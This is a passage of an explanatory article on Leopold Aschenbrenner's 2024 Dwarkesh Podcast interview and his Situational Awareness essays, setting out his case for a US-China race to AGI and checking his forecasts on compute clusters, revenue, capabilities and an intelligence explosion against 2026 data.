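# Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview and the idea of a national-security race to AGI

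## The episode, its speaker and the argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled person. The race framing is the view that AGI is above all a contest between states, chiefly the United States and China, and that the US must win it for its own security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a 22-year-old German researcher, argued for this view at length in two works released on 4 June 2024. They were Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview of about four and a half hours on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Aschenbrenner's own essay series, *Situational Awareness* (2024). OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had dismissed Aschenbrenner that April, and he was now starting an investment firm.

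The series runs to 165 pages and about 50,000 words, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). It has five numbered parts, the first two of which forecast AGI and what comes after it. The third covers the cost of computing, the security of the laboratories, the control of AI systems and the rivalry with China. The fourth describes a government project to build AGI, and the fifth is a short closing essay. Aschenbrenner says his sources are public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", meaning talk among AI researchers in San Francisco.

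Patel and Aschenbrenner knew each other well, though Patel still disputed large parts of the argument on air. Patel opens by calling Aschenbrenner "my friend" and probably the most important of three people from whom he has learned about AI. Aschenbrenner replies that he found the podcast when its best episode had a couple of hundred views. They had met as students, through the circle around the economist Tyler Cowen, and were in constant contact in San Francisco in the year before the recording. Patel also mentions a grant of about $20,000 that supported him for some six months after college. It came from the Future Fund, a foundation where Aschenbrenner worked in 2022. The series lists Patel among the people whose conversations shaped it.

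Aschenbrenner grew up in Berlin, the son of an East German mother and a West German father who met shortly after the Wall fell. A great-grandmother who had lived under the Nazis and then under the East German dictatorship helped raise him, and he says this history makes war and tyranny feel closer to him than to most Americans. He skipped several grades, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19, in 2021 according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He majored in mathematics, statistics and economics. A paper he wrote at 17, on economic growth and threats to humanity's survival, impressed Cowen, who nonetheless advised him against graduate school. After some economic research at Oxford and elsewhere, he joined the Future Fund, a foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency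 exchange FTX. Its team of four planned to give away billions of dollars, but the foundation collapsed abruptly in November 2022 when Bankman-Fried's fraud came to light. Aschenbrenner then joined OpenAI as one of the first members of its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check.

### How the time was divided

The episode's own timestamps give the following division, with the headings slightly shortened.

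| Starts at | Subject | Minutes (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00:00 | The trillion-dollar cluster and unhobbling | 21 |
| 0:20:31 | AI 2028: the return of history | 20 |
| 0:40:26 | Espionage and American AI superiority | 28 |
| 1:08:20 | Geopolitical implications of AI | 23 |
| 1:31:23 | State-led or private-led AI | 41 |
| 2:12:23 | Valedictorian of Columbia at 19 | 18 |
| 2:30:35 | What happened at OpenAI | 15 |
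| 2:45:11 | Accelerating AI research progress | 41 |
| 3:25:58 | Alignment | 15 |
| 3:41:26 | Germany and foreign perspectives | 16 |
| 3:57:04 | Patel's immigration story | 11 |
| 4:07:58 | Launching an AGI hedge fund | 11 |
| 4:19:14 | Lessons from the Second World War | 10 |
| 4:29:08 | Coda: Frederick the Great | brief |

National security takes up almost two hours without a break, from the "return of history" to the end of the debate on state control. The technical forecast and alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) together take about an hour and a quarter. Patel remarks that almost nobody he talks to thinks about the geopolitics of AI, and that he had not made an episode about it before. He objects most in the two longest blocks, which last 41 minutes each. In one he doubts that a government should hold the technology, and in the other that automated researchers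 would speed up AI as much as Aschenbrenner expects.

Most of what Aschenbrenner says in the interview is also in his essays, but some of it is new. He gives a detailed account of his dismissal from OpenAI, which the front page of the series mentions only as a former employer. He is also more specific about Gulf money. The essays warn in general terms against putting AI data centres in "dictatorships that offer easy money", while in the interview he names the United Arab Emirates. He then alleges that several years earlier OpenAI's leaders had drawn up a plan to raise money for AGI, and to sell it, by getting the American, Chinese and Russian governments to bid against one another. He presents this as hearsay, saying that he had heard it from several people, though not during his time at the company, and had not seen the memo about it.

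The interview's largest addition to the essays is the dispute over government control. Patel spends most of an hour pressing the libertarian objection, which Aschenbrenner deals with in a few lines of the essays. Patel asks why the most important technology should be put in the hands of a top-down government if the reason for beating China is to stop a top-down authoritarian system from winning. Aschenbrenner answers that the alternative is to trust the head of a private company with the most powerful weapon ever made, while courts, Congress and the Constitution have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. Patel ends up "somewhat on the way there", but only for a world in which machines can take over AI research.

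### The terms

Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) defines AGI as technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Aschenbrenner pictures it as a "drop-in remote worker" that would join video calls, take on a project, write a first draft, collect comments, test its own code and come back for further instructions. His argument depends on it being able to do the job of an AI researcher, not every human job.

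Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Aschenbrenner compares the gap to the one between a high-school student and a professor who understands quantum physics.

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. The New Atlantis illustrates this with a twelve-foot tyrannosaur and a two-foot rooster, which are less than one order of magnitude apart. Half an order of magnitude is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Aschenbrenner uses these units to measure growth in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same result with a tenth of the computation therefore counts for as much as using ten times the computation. He separately considers "unhobbling", which means removing limits on how a trained model can use its abilities, for instance by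 letting it reason at length or operate a computer.

A cluster is a set of AI chips linked to train or run one model. Engineers usually state its size in electric power. Aschenbrenner puts the cluster that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at very roughly 10 megawatts and $500 million. The "trillion-dollar cluster" he projects for 2030 would draw 100 gigawatts, roughly 10,000 times as much power, and would use over a fifth of US electricity production.

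Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them has the model without doing the research or training. Aschenbrenner likens stealing a superintelligence's weights to getting a copy of the atomic bomb. Algorithmic secrets are a laboratory's unpublished methods for training a better model with the same computation, and a thief who has only these must still train a model.

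An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that begins when AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Aschenbrenner supports the idea with some arithmetic. Algorithms have been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude in a decade. Once AGI exists, its owners could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers on the chips available by then. If those researchers did ten years' work in one, they would improve algorithms by five orders of magnitude in about a year, starting from a system that already matched human experts.

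### The argument in six premises

Aschenbrenner tells Patel that much of the series is "primarily descriptive", and he calls its forecast the "modal", or most probable, version of the decade. In the closing essay, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he writes that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. But the same essay also sets out a creed he calls "AGI Realism", which mixes forecast with advice. It holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up".

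Aschenbrenner does not number his premises, but the argument can be reduced to six. Most of them depend on earlier ones. For example, states would race this hard only for something that decides wars, and a government would take over the work only if companies could not protect it. The words in brackets mark each premise as a prediction or a recommendation, a distinction he makes most explicitly for the last one.

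1. AGI will probably arrive by about 2027 (prediction). In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* Aschenbrenner calls this "strikingly plausible". He likens GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. Computation and algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year, and unhobbling adds more, so he expects another jump of that size by 2027. On air he gives 2027 or 2028 as the time when models will be as smart as the smartest experts.

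2. Superintelligence will follow within a year or two and will decide the military balance (prediction). The intelligence explosion accounts for the speed. In *The Free World Must Prevail* Aschenbrenner explains the military effect: superintelligent systems would also do weapons research, and could pack decades of it into a few years. A lead of one to three years might then be worth as much as the 20 or 30 years of technology that separated the US-led coalition from Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. He thinks it would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could strike back.

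3. The laboratories cannot keep their work from China (a judgement about 2024, with a recommendation attached). Aschenbrenner tells Patel that stealing the laboratories' methods is "all extremely easy", and he expects Chinese intelligence to try much harder as the stakes become plain. He wants the laboratories locked down at once, because he thinks they will otherwise leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He does not expect them to act in time.

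4. China will make an all-out effort once its leaders see the stakes (prediction). The Chinese Communist Party would steal the algorithms and build larger clusters than the United States can. In the previous decade, he notes, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire US has. The prediction is conditional on the party's waking up to AGI, and Aschenbrenner says he is "really uncertain" how seriously China was taking the matter at the time of the interview.

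5. Safety, and any agreement with China, depend on a clear lead for a coalition of democracies under the United States (recommendation, resting on a prediction about how rivals behave). With a lead of two months, Aschenbrenner argues, the US would race ahead even if its newest system showed signs of going wrong. With two years it could stop and investigate. He also thinks that a treaty between near-equals would fail, because either side could gain a decisive advantage through breakout, that is, by leaving the agreement and racing ahead before the other could respond. So he would first protect the secrets, build the clusters in the US and get visibly ahead. Only then would he offer China a deal: a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on its computing power.

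6. The US government will take charge of the work, and should (prediction and recommendation). In *IV. The Project* Aschenbrenner expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. It need not mean nationalisation. He thinks a defence contract more likely, or a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud-computing companies and the state. The intelligence explosion would be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030. "My main claim is not normative, but descriptive," he writes, meaning that he is saying what will happen and not what ought to. But most of the essay gives reasons for wanting the project, among them security against spies and a "sane chain of command", and he calls it the only sane option available. To Patel he admits to "very mixed feelings" about it, and says that he does not see the alternative.

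## Trillion-dollar clusters and AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner gets his date for AGI by extending the trends in computation, algorithms and unhobbling that produced GPT-4. Computation is the easiest of these to check, because a cluster costs money, draws electricity and shows up in satellite images.

### The clusters

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, one of the essays behind the interview, Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and multiplies its computing power by ten every two years. He measures it in H100 equivalents, meaning the quantity of other chips that does the same work as one H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2024.

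| Year | Computing power (GPT-4 cluster = 1) | H100 equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 10 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 100 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 1,000 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
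| 2030 | 10,000 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

Tenfold growth in two years is half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, per year. Aschenbrenner tells Patel that the computation used to train the largest systems had grown at this rate for almost a decade, and that the table only extends that trend.

The first row relies on an estimate by analysts outside OpenAI that GPT-4's cluster had about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. An H100 does the work of two or three A100s, so the cluster had roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents. Renting 25,000 A100s at a dollar per chip per hour for two to three years would cost between $440 million and $660 million. Aschenbrenner counts years of use because a company that wants one of the world's largest clusters cannot rent it for three months. It has to build the cluster, which it also needs for experiments,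 failed runs and other models. He allows one kilowatt per H100 equivalent, including cooling and networking. The 100 GW cluster at the end of the table would consume 876 terawatt-hours if it ran all year, compared with annual US electricity production of about 4,250.

Aschenbrenner expects cost to rise more slowly than computing power because he assumes that a dollar will buy about 35% more computation each year. At 2022 prices, the last cluster would cost 10,000 times $500 million, or $5 trillion, but this assumption lowers his estimate to about $1 trillion. He thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing only $100 billion or less, so his 2027 forecast does not depend on the trillion-dollar cluster. He expects that cluster to be used for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proves harder to build than he thinks.

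Patel doubts that anyone can find the electricity. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had told him on an earlier episode that energy would hold AI back, and Patel calls a 100 GW data centre a project for a state. Aschenbrenner proposes natural gas, and works out the details in his essay on clusters. The fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to generate almost 150 GW. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could finish in ten months if each drilled three a month. He estimates that the power stations would cost about $100 billion and take two years to build. Patel later returned to the question in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, which estimates that power generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost, so paying double for quick delivery could easily be worth it. The two years look optimistic, though. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026),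 a review of how the predictions turned out, reports that waits for the largest gas turbines reached six years.

Besides training clusters, companies must pay for chips to run the finished models for customers. Aschenbrenner projects that total AI investment will roughly double every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2028. He expects it to pass $1 trillion in 2027, or about 3% of US GDP. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at 0.4% of GDP. But between 1841 and 1850, British investors put a total of about 40% of a year's GDP into railways. The same share of US GDP would be about $11 trillion.

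Investors will pay for this only if revenue follows. OpenAI's annualised revenue reportedly doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Aschenbrenner supposes that it reaches $10 billion by the end of 2024 and keeps doubling every six months. It would then reach $80 billion in mid-2026 and pass $100 billion about two months later. To show that such a sum is possible, he imagines Microsoft selling an AI add-on at $100 a month to a third of its 300 million Office subscribers, which would bring in $120 billion a year. Patel objects that $100 a month is a lot for a third of Office users, and Aschenbrenner replies that it is the price of a few hours of an average office worker's time.

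### Effective compute and unhobbling

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner attributes half of the annual growth in effective compute to larger clusters and half to better algorithms. He compares the four years before GPT-4 with the four years after it. The figures below are in orders of magnitude.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
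| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 (best guess 2) |
| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess 5) |
| Unhobbling, outside the total | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The best evidence of algorithmic progress comes from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2021, the computation needed to reach a given score fell by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. Estimates for language models are similar but less certain, partly because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods.

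Aschenbrenner also uses prices to estimate how much algorithms have improved. Laboratories usually increase a model's size and the amount of its training text in equal proportion, so a hundred times the computation gives a model ten times as large, which should cost about ten times as much to run. But GPT-4 cost about the same at launch as GPT-3 had. He infers that better algorithms offset the expected increase, and that they supplied about half of the growth in effective compute between the two models. He calls this calculation naive, since a trick that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train.

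Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, is a little high by his own figures. Two gains of half an order of magnitude each per year add up to four orders of magnitude over four years, a factor of 10,000. The total reaches five only if someone builds the $100 billion cluster by 2027, or if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, instead of March 2023, when it was released.

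Unhobbling fits this scale least well, and Aschenbrenner admits that its gains are hard to convert into effective compute. He guesses that they are roughly as large as the gains from bigger clusters. In one of the essay's examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made a small model as popular with raters as a model more than 100 times larger without that training. In another, asking a model to reason step by step was worth more than a tenfold increase in computation on mathematics problems. Aschenbrenner also cites tests of agents (models that carry out jobs on a computer) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The same underlying model's success rate rose from 5% to nearly 40% with better training after the main run, better tools and better supporting software.

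An addendum to the essay explains why Aschenbrenner thinks AGI is so likely to arrive in this particular decade. He had once thought it arrogant to single out the present. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty is about how many orders of magnitude AGI will take, and that a period of years matters only for how many it covers. The 2020s would cover more than ten, whereas Moore's law, the old trend in chip performance, covered at most one to one and a half per decade. This growth cannot last, because spending can rise from $1 million to $1 trillion only once, and no economy could then multiply it by another thousand. So if AGI does not come within five to ten years, he writes, it may be a long way off.

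### From minutes of thought to months

Aschenbrenner hoped most for models that could think for longer. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. He treats each token as a word of a person's inner monologue and assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. GPT-4 could reason usefully for only a few hundred tokens, or about three minutes of thought. A few thousand tokens would be half an hour, and a few hundred thousand would be a working week. Three million would be 500 hours, or three months at 40 hours a week.

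Going from hundreds of tokens to millions increases "test-time compute", the computation a model uses while answering, by four orders of magnitude. To estimate the equivalent gain in training compute, Aschenbrenner uses a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play improved performance as much as one more order of magnitude in training. At that rate, four orders of magnitude more test-time compute would be worth about three in training, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence for office work, and Aschenbrenner introduces the comparison with an "if".

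Patel asks why this should be easy, given that evolution took so long to produce deliberate thought and that few animals have it. Aschenbrenner answers that models already have most of the ability and lack a few habits, such as making a plan or noticing a mistake and going back. The internet contains almost no records of someone's complete train of thought during a month of work, so models never had the chance to learn these habits. He thinks a modest amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces what worked, might be enough. He estimates this will take six months to three years.

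### The objections

Aschenbrenner raises the problem of limited training text, which he calls the data wall. Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web, contains about 30 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, and Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A model gains almost nothing from the same text after about 16 passes, but he tells Patel that repetition might stretch the supply tenfold. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the text would support a model with at most 100 times GPT-4's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that allows two years of growth from 2022. By his own arithmetic, the existing method was running out of text by the time of the interview, and everything he forecast for 2025 to 2027 depended on methods that no laboratory had yet published.

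He grants in the essay that there is "a very real chance things stall out", but he expects otherwise, by analogy with how people study. A model in training skims a mathematics textbook once, while a student reads a page, thinks about it, fails at some exercises and tries again until it makes sense. Nobody needed to train models the student's way while text was plentiful. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had already learned in both ways, first by imitating human games and then by playing millions against itself.

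Patel objects that he can see why training on the web works, but the rest of the case relies on first-principles arguments that build on one another, and perhaps nobody understands how people learn. He also asks whether it is luck that the web holds just enough text to bring a model to the point where it can teach itself. Aschenbrenner concedes that he would have been less confident with a tenth of the text. With a thousandth, he says, the amount of useful computation would have been a million times smaller, and models would have been barely better than GPT-2.

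Patel's best objection is to the unit of measurement. He imagines someone in the 1950s forecasting the moon landing from the supply of "effective jet fuel", meaning fuel multiplied by gains in engine efficiency. Rockets need fuel, but this would be an odd way to date the landing. Aschenbrenner replies that AI has a regularity that rocketry lacked. Researchers had measured how a model's errors fall as computation grows, and the relation had held over about 15 orders of magnitude. Patel points out that it held only for predicting the next token, and that the data wall was about to interrupt it. Aschenbrenner then says that unhobbling is separate from the curve, and that results on practical tests also improve steadily with scale. OpenAI had shown this for coding problems over six orders of magnitude. When Patel asks what is on the vertical axis, Aschenbrenner says it is a benchmark score "or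 whatever".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published a similar criticism the same month in *AI scaling myths*. They wrote that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text and do not guarantee that new abilities will keep appearing. They also expected training data to run short. Axios reported in June 2024 that most experts did not expect AGI to develop from language models, and that Aschenbrenner was in a minority within the industry.

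### Computing power, two and a half years later

The forecast for the clusters has held up well so far. The table predicted 1 GW for 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the largest data centre, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI, came next at about 946 MW. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

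The match is as good when measured in chips. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, compared with 3.2-fold in Aschenbrenner's table. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, exactly his figure for that year, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass a million in July 2026. Epoch AI based its growth rate on only ten record-holders, and its simulations of errors in the data gave rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

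A data centre is not the same as a training cluster, however. Its owner may divide it among many jobs or link several sites for a single job, although linking sites is still uncommon. The buildings show that companies could assemble the cluster Aschenbrenner described for 2026, but not that anyone has trained one model on it.

The later rows of the table look much less likely. The largest site that Epoch AI expects for 2028 is a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin of about 2.3 GW, less than a quarter of the forecast 10 GW. The shortfall in computing power is smaller, because newer chips do more work per watt. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028, compared with 10 million in the table. To reach the forecast 100 GW in 2030, the largest site would have to grow 44-fold in two years. Epoch AI studied more than 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019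 and 2025 and found that power use had doubled each year. It projected that the largest system in 2030 would use 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Total spending is ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and Quartz (2026) gives projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Aschenbrenner expected $500 billion from the whole world. The four companies' total includes some spending on things other than AI, but it also excludes spending by everyone else.

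### Does a bigger cluster bring AGI closer?

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that complicate this method. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the most capable in the world when released, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

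Aschenbrenner uses estimates that put GPT-4's training at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations. His trend of half an order of magnitude a year multiplies that by 100 over four years, so a leading model of 2026 should have taken between 8 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁷. Most of the Claude models used at most an eighth of the lower figure. The gap is even larger for the 10 GW cluster in the 2028 row. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes such a cluster completing 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days, more than 500 times what those models needed.

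So the clusters arrived roughly on time, and at least one leading company got its results without correspondingly large training runs. This makes the table less useful for dating AGI. Patel's comparison with jet fuel looks better than it did in 2024, since cluster size turned out to be a poor guide to progress. The broader argument is less affected, because Aschenbrenner had told Patel that "compute is actually overrated" and had written that algorithms and unhobbling together might account for most of the progress. Effective compute could still have grown as fast as he said, with more of it coming from algorithms, though outsiders can't measure that share well.

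The clusters are still useful. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Serving customers also takes a great deal of computing power. Larger clusters therefore still help produce more capable models, but they do so through experiments, so counting a rival's chips reveals less about its models than the table suggests. This matters in a contest between states because satellite images can show a rival's data centres but not its algorithms.

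### Revenue

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the annualised revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, compared with $10 billion in Aschenbrenner's extrapolation, and $30 billion at the start of 2026, compared with $40 billion. It jumped to $105 billion by August 2026, almost exactly when the extrapolation passes $100 billion. The writer Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, says the total reached $100 billion in July. The superforecasters in Todd's comparison had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

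But Aschenbrenner extrapolated one company's revenue, and the milestone in his essay was $100 billion at a single technology giant by mid-2026. OpenAI had a little over $40 billion in August and Anthropic reportedly $65 billion. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated by comparison, because it counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Aschenbrenner was too early on the milestone but about right on the speed of growth. You and Bye trace the acceleration of 2026 to agents that write software, which is the kind of product he expected to bring in the revenue.

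It is unclear whether revenue will justify the investment. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn takes a common forecast that the large cloud companies will spend $750 billion on data centres in 2026. He doubles it to allow for profit margins, which gives the $1.5 trillion that customers would have to spend over the life of the equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, customers would have to spend $300 billion a year on the 2026 equipment alone, about three times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together.

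### Capability and the date of AGI

Aschenbrenner said in the interview that the test was whether, a year later, a model would exist that could think coherently for a few thousand tokens. OpenAI released one three months later, in September 2024. Called o1, it was the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with R1 and described its method. Reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of reasoning, had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. These results answered much of Patel's doubt about whether anyone could train models to think for longer, at least where a computer can check the result.

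Dubach counts this among the predictions that came true, and credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing a kind of model that did not yet exist. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until two months before the interview, so the prediction is less impressive as extrapolation. Dubach accepts that people close to the laboratories had better information, but denies that they already agreed on this approach.

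The easy tests soon stopped being informative. Aschenbrenner expected models to master GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a generation or two. At the time, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% and specialists with doctorates scored about 80%. Dubach reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3% by May 2026.

Task length is a better measure of progress toward the "drop-in remote worker". A November 2026 METR study of the abilities that matter for AI research measured tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025, the longest tasks that models could complete half the time were about an hour long. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

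Twenty-seven hours is most of a working week. On Aschenbrenner's scale of thinking time, only the step from a week to several months remains. At METR's rate, the models would reach 500 hours, his three months of work, early in 2028. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check, and models that fail half the time need supervision. Still, the progress is close to what he forecast, and faster than most people in 2024 thought possible. It was more gradual than his most extreme case. He had told Patel that AGI might come as early as 2025 if long thinking proved very easy to unlock, but the reasoning models that arrived soon afterward were not AGI.

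Forecasters have moved towards his date. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for expecting AGI early, tracks the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update shortened the group's forecasts slightly again. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 went much further. All its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

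Aschenbrenner defines AGI as an AI that can fully do the job of an AI researcher. By that definition, his prediction has neither succeeded nor failed, and it has a year left. Calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" was fair in June 2024 and is cautious now. The support for it comes mostly from what the models can do and much less from the size of the clusters. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one laboratory, which is also where Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to begin.

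## From AGI to a decisive military advantage

Aschenbrenner argues that two developments after AGI would make a lead of a few months a matter of national survival. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which 100 million automated researchers would do a decade's work in a year. The superintelligence they produce would then speed up robotics, weapons and other technology in the same way, and robots would manufacture the results in bulk. Whoever is ahead would gain an advantage like the coalition's in the Gulf War of 1991. With AGI alone, the stakes would be lower. If a Chinese laboratory matched the best American model half a year late, American companies would lose some sales, and both countries would then spend years putting the technology to use.

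A short lead matters only if an intelligence explosion widens it and the leader can turn better software into weapons. Algorithms normally improve by half an order of magnitude a year, so a laboratory six months behind can make up the difference with 1.8 times as much computing power. In an intelligence explosion running ten times as fast, it would need about 300 times as much. Aschenbrenner tells Patel that superintelligence could also compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of weapons development, the lower end of his estimate of the technological gap in the Gulf War. A six-month lead is worth five years, and a three-month lead is worth two and a half years, a common gap between modern armed forces. These shorter leads would be decisive only if progress were much faster than tenfold, or if the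 leader used the time to stop its rival from catching up.

### A hundred million researchers

Patel doubts that adding researchers speeds up research this much. He cites Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who observed that the world has about 100 times as many researchers as it had a century ago, but progress is not 100 times faster.

Aschenbrenner replies that each new advance requires proportionally more research than the one before. Every tenfold increase in the total research done so far multiplies the result, such as the efficiency of an algorithm, by the same factor. Effort therefore has to keep multiplying to hold progress steady, a pattern that fits the past century. Progress speeds up only when effort grows much faster than before, so the outcome depends on the size of the increase. He supposes that AI needed ten times the research effort over the last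 four or five years to keep up its pace, and says automation would supply 100,000 or a million times. A factor of 100,000 is five tenfold steps, which at that rate would produce 20 to 25 years of progress. He estimates only a decade of progress, which allows for much of the added effort to be wasted.

This calculation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. When Patel points out that each automated researcher would need to run large experiments, Aschenbrenner concedes that this is a constraint, and the conversation moves on. In his essays, he treats it as a serious bottleneck but argues that researchers could get much more out of the same computing power by choosing experiments better and avoiding bugs.

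Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that treats labour and experimental computing power as about equally important, so that research output rises with the square root of each. If computing power stays fixed, 100,000 times the labour gives only about 300 times the output. That is two and a half tenfold increases, or 10 to 12 years of progress, which is just enough to support Aschenbrenner's figure of a decade.

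Even this is generous, because in the formula thinking can replace experiments without limit. If a training run takes two months and the next idea depends on its result, extra researchers cannot shorten the wait. Aschenbrenner agrees that sequential work is worth more than parallel work, and suggests running 100,000 AI researchers at 100 times human speed. Their faster thinking would not shorten the training run.

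Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought. They estimated about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The case Aschenbrenner presents as most likely is near the optimistic end of their range.

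Patel also asks why OpenAI does not hire everyone with an IQ of 150. There are hundreds of thousands of such people, and the company had at most a few hundred people working on algorithms. He suggests that large groups are hard to manage, and he expects the same of AI systems. Aschenbrenner blames the burden of training. A laboratory that took on 100,000 novices would spend all its time teaching them, and few would ever match Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT models. But a company could copy an automated Radford along with everything it had learned. This answer is good on hiring but weaker on management, since nobody has run a research organisation with a million members, human or otherwise.

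It is also not obvious that anyone could afford 100 million AI researchers. Patel calculates that GPT-4o produced an hour's worth of human thought for about ten cents. A model 1,000 times as expensive to run would cost $100 an hour, or $10 billion an hour for 100 million researchers. Aschenbrenner expects the price per token to stay roughly level, as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If it rises tenfold, he says, there will be 10 million researchers instead of 100 million, which by his reckoning would remove only one of the five tenfold steps.

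Patel points out that after electricity arrived, factory owners took decades to replace the shafts and pulleys of the steam age with separate electric motors. He thinks getting millions of AI researchers to work together might take as long. Aschenbrenner accepts that such delays are real, and says this is why the intelligence explosion would start in AI research, where the work is all on computers and success is easy to measure. Patel questions whether AI research is that simple.

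Another objection is that separate teams often make the same invention at about the same time, which would keep any lead short. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no model since GPT-4 has stayed ahead of its competitors for as long as GPT-4 did. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. If AI research ran at ten times its normal speed, three months would be equivalent to two and a half years of research, so a short lead could still grow into a large one. But the rival would also be starting its own intelligence explosion within three months.

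### Automated research in 2026

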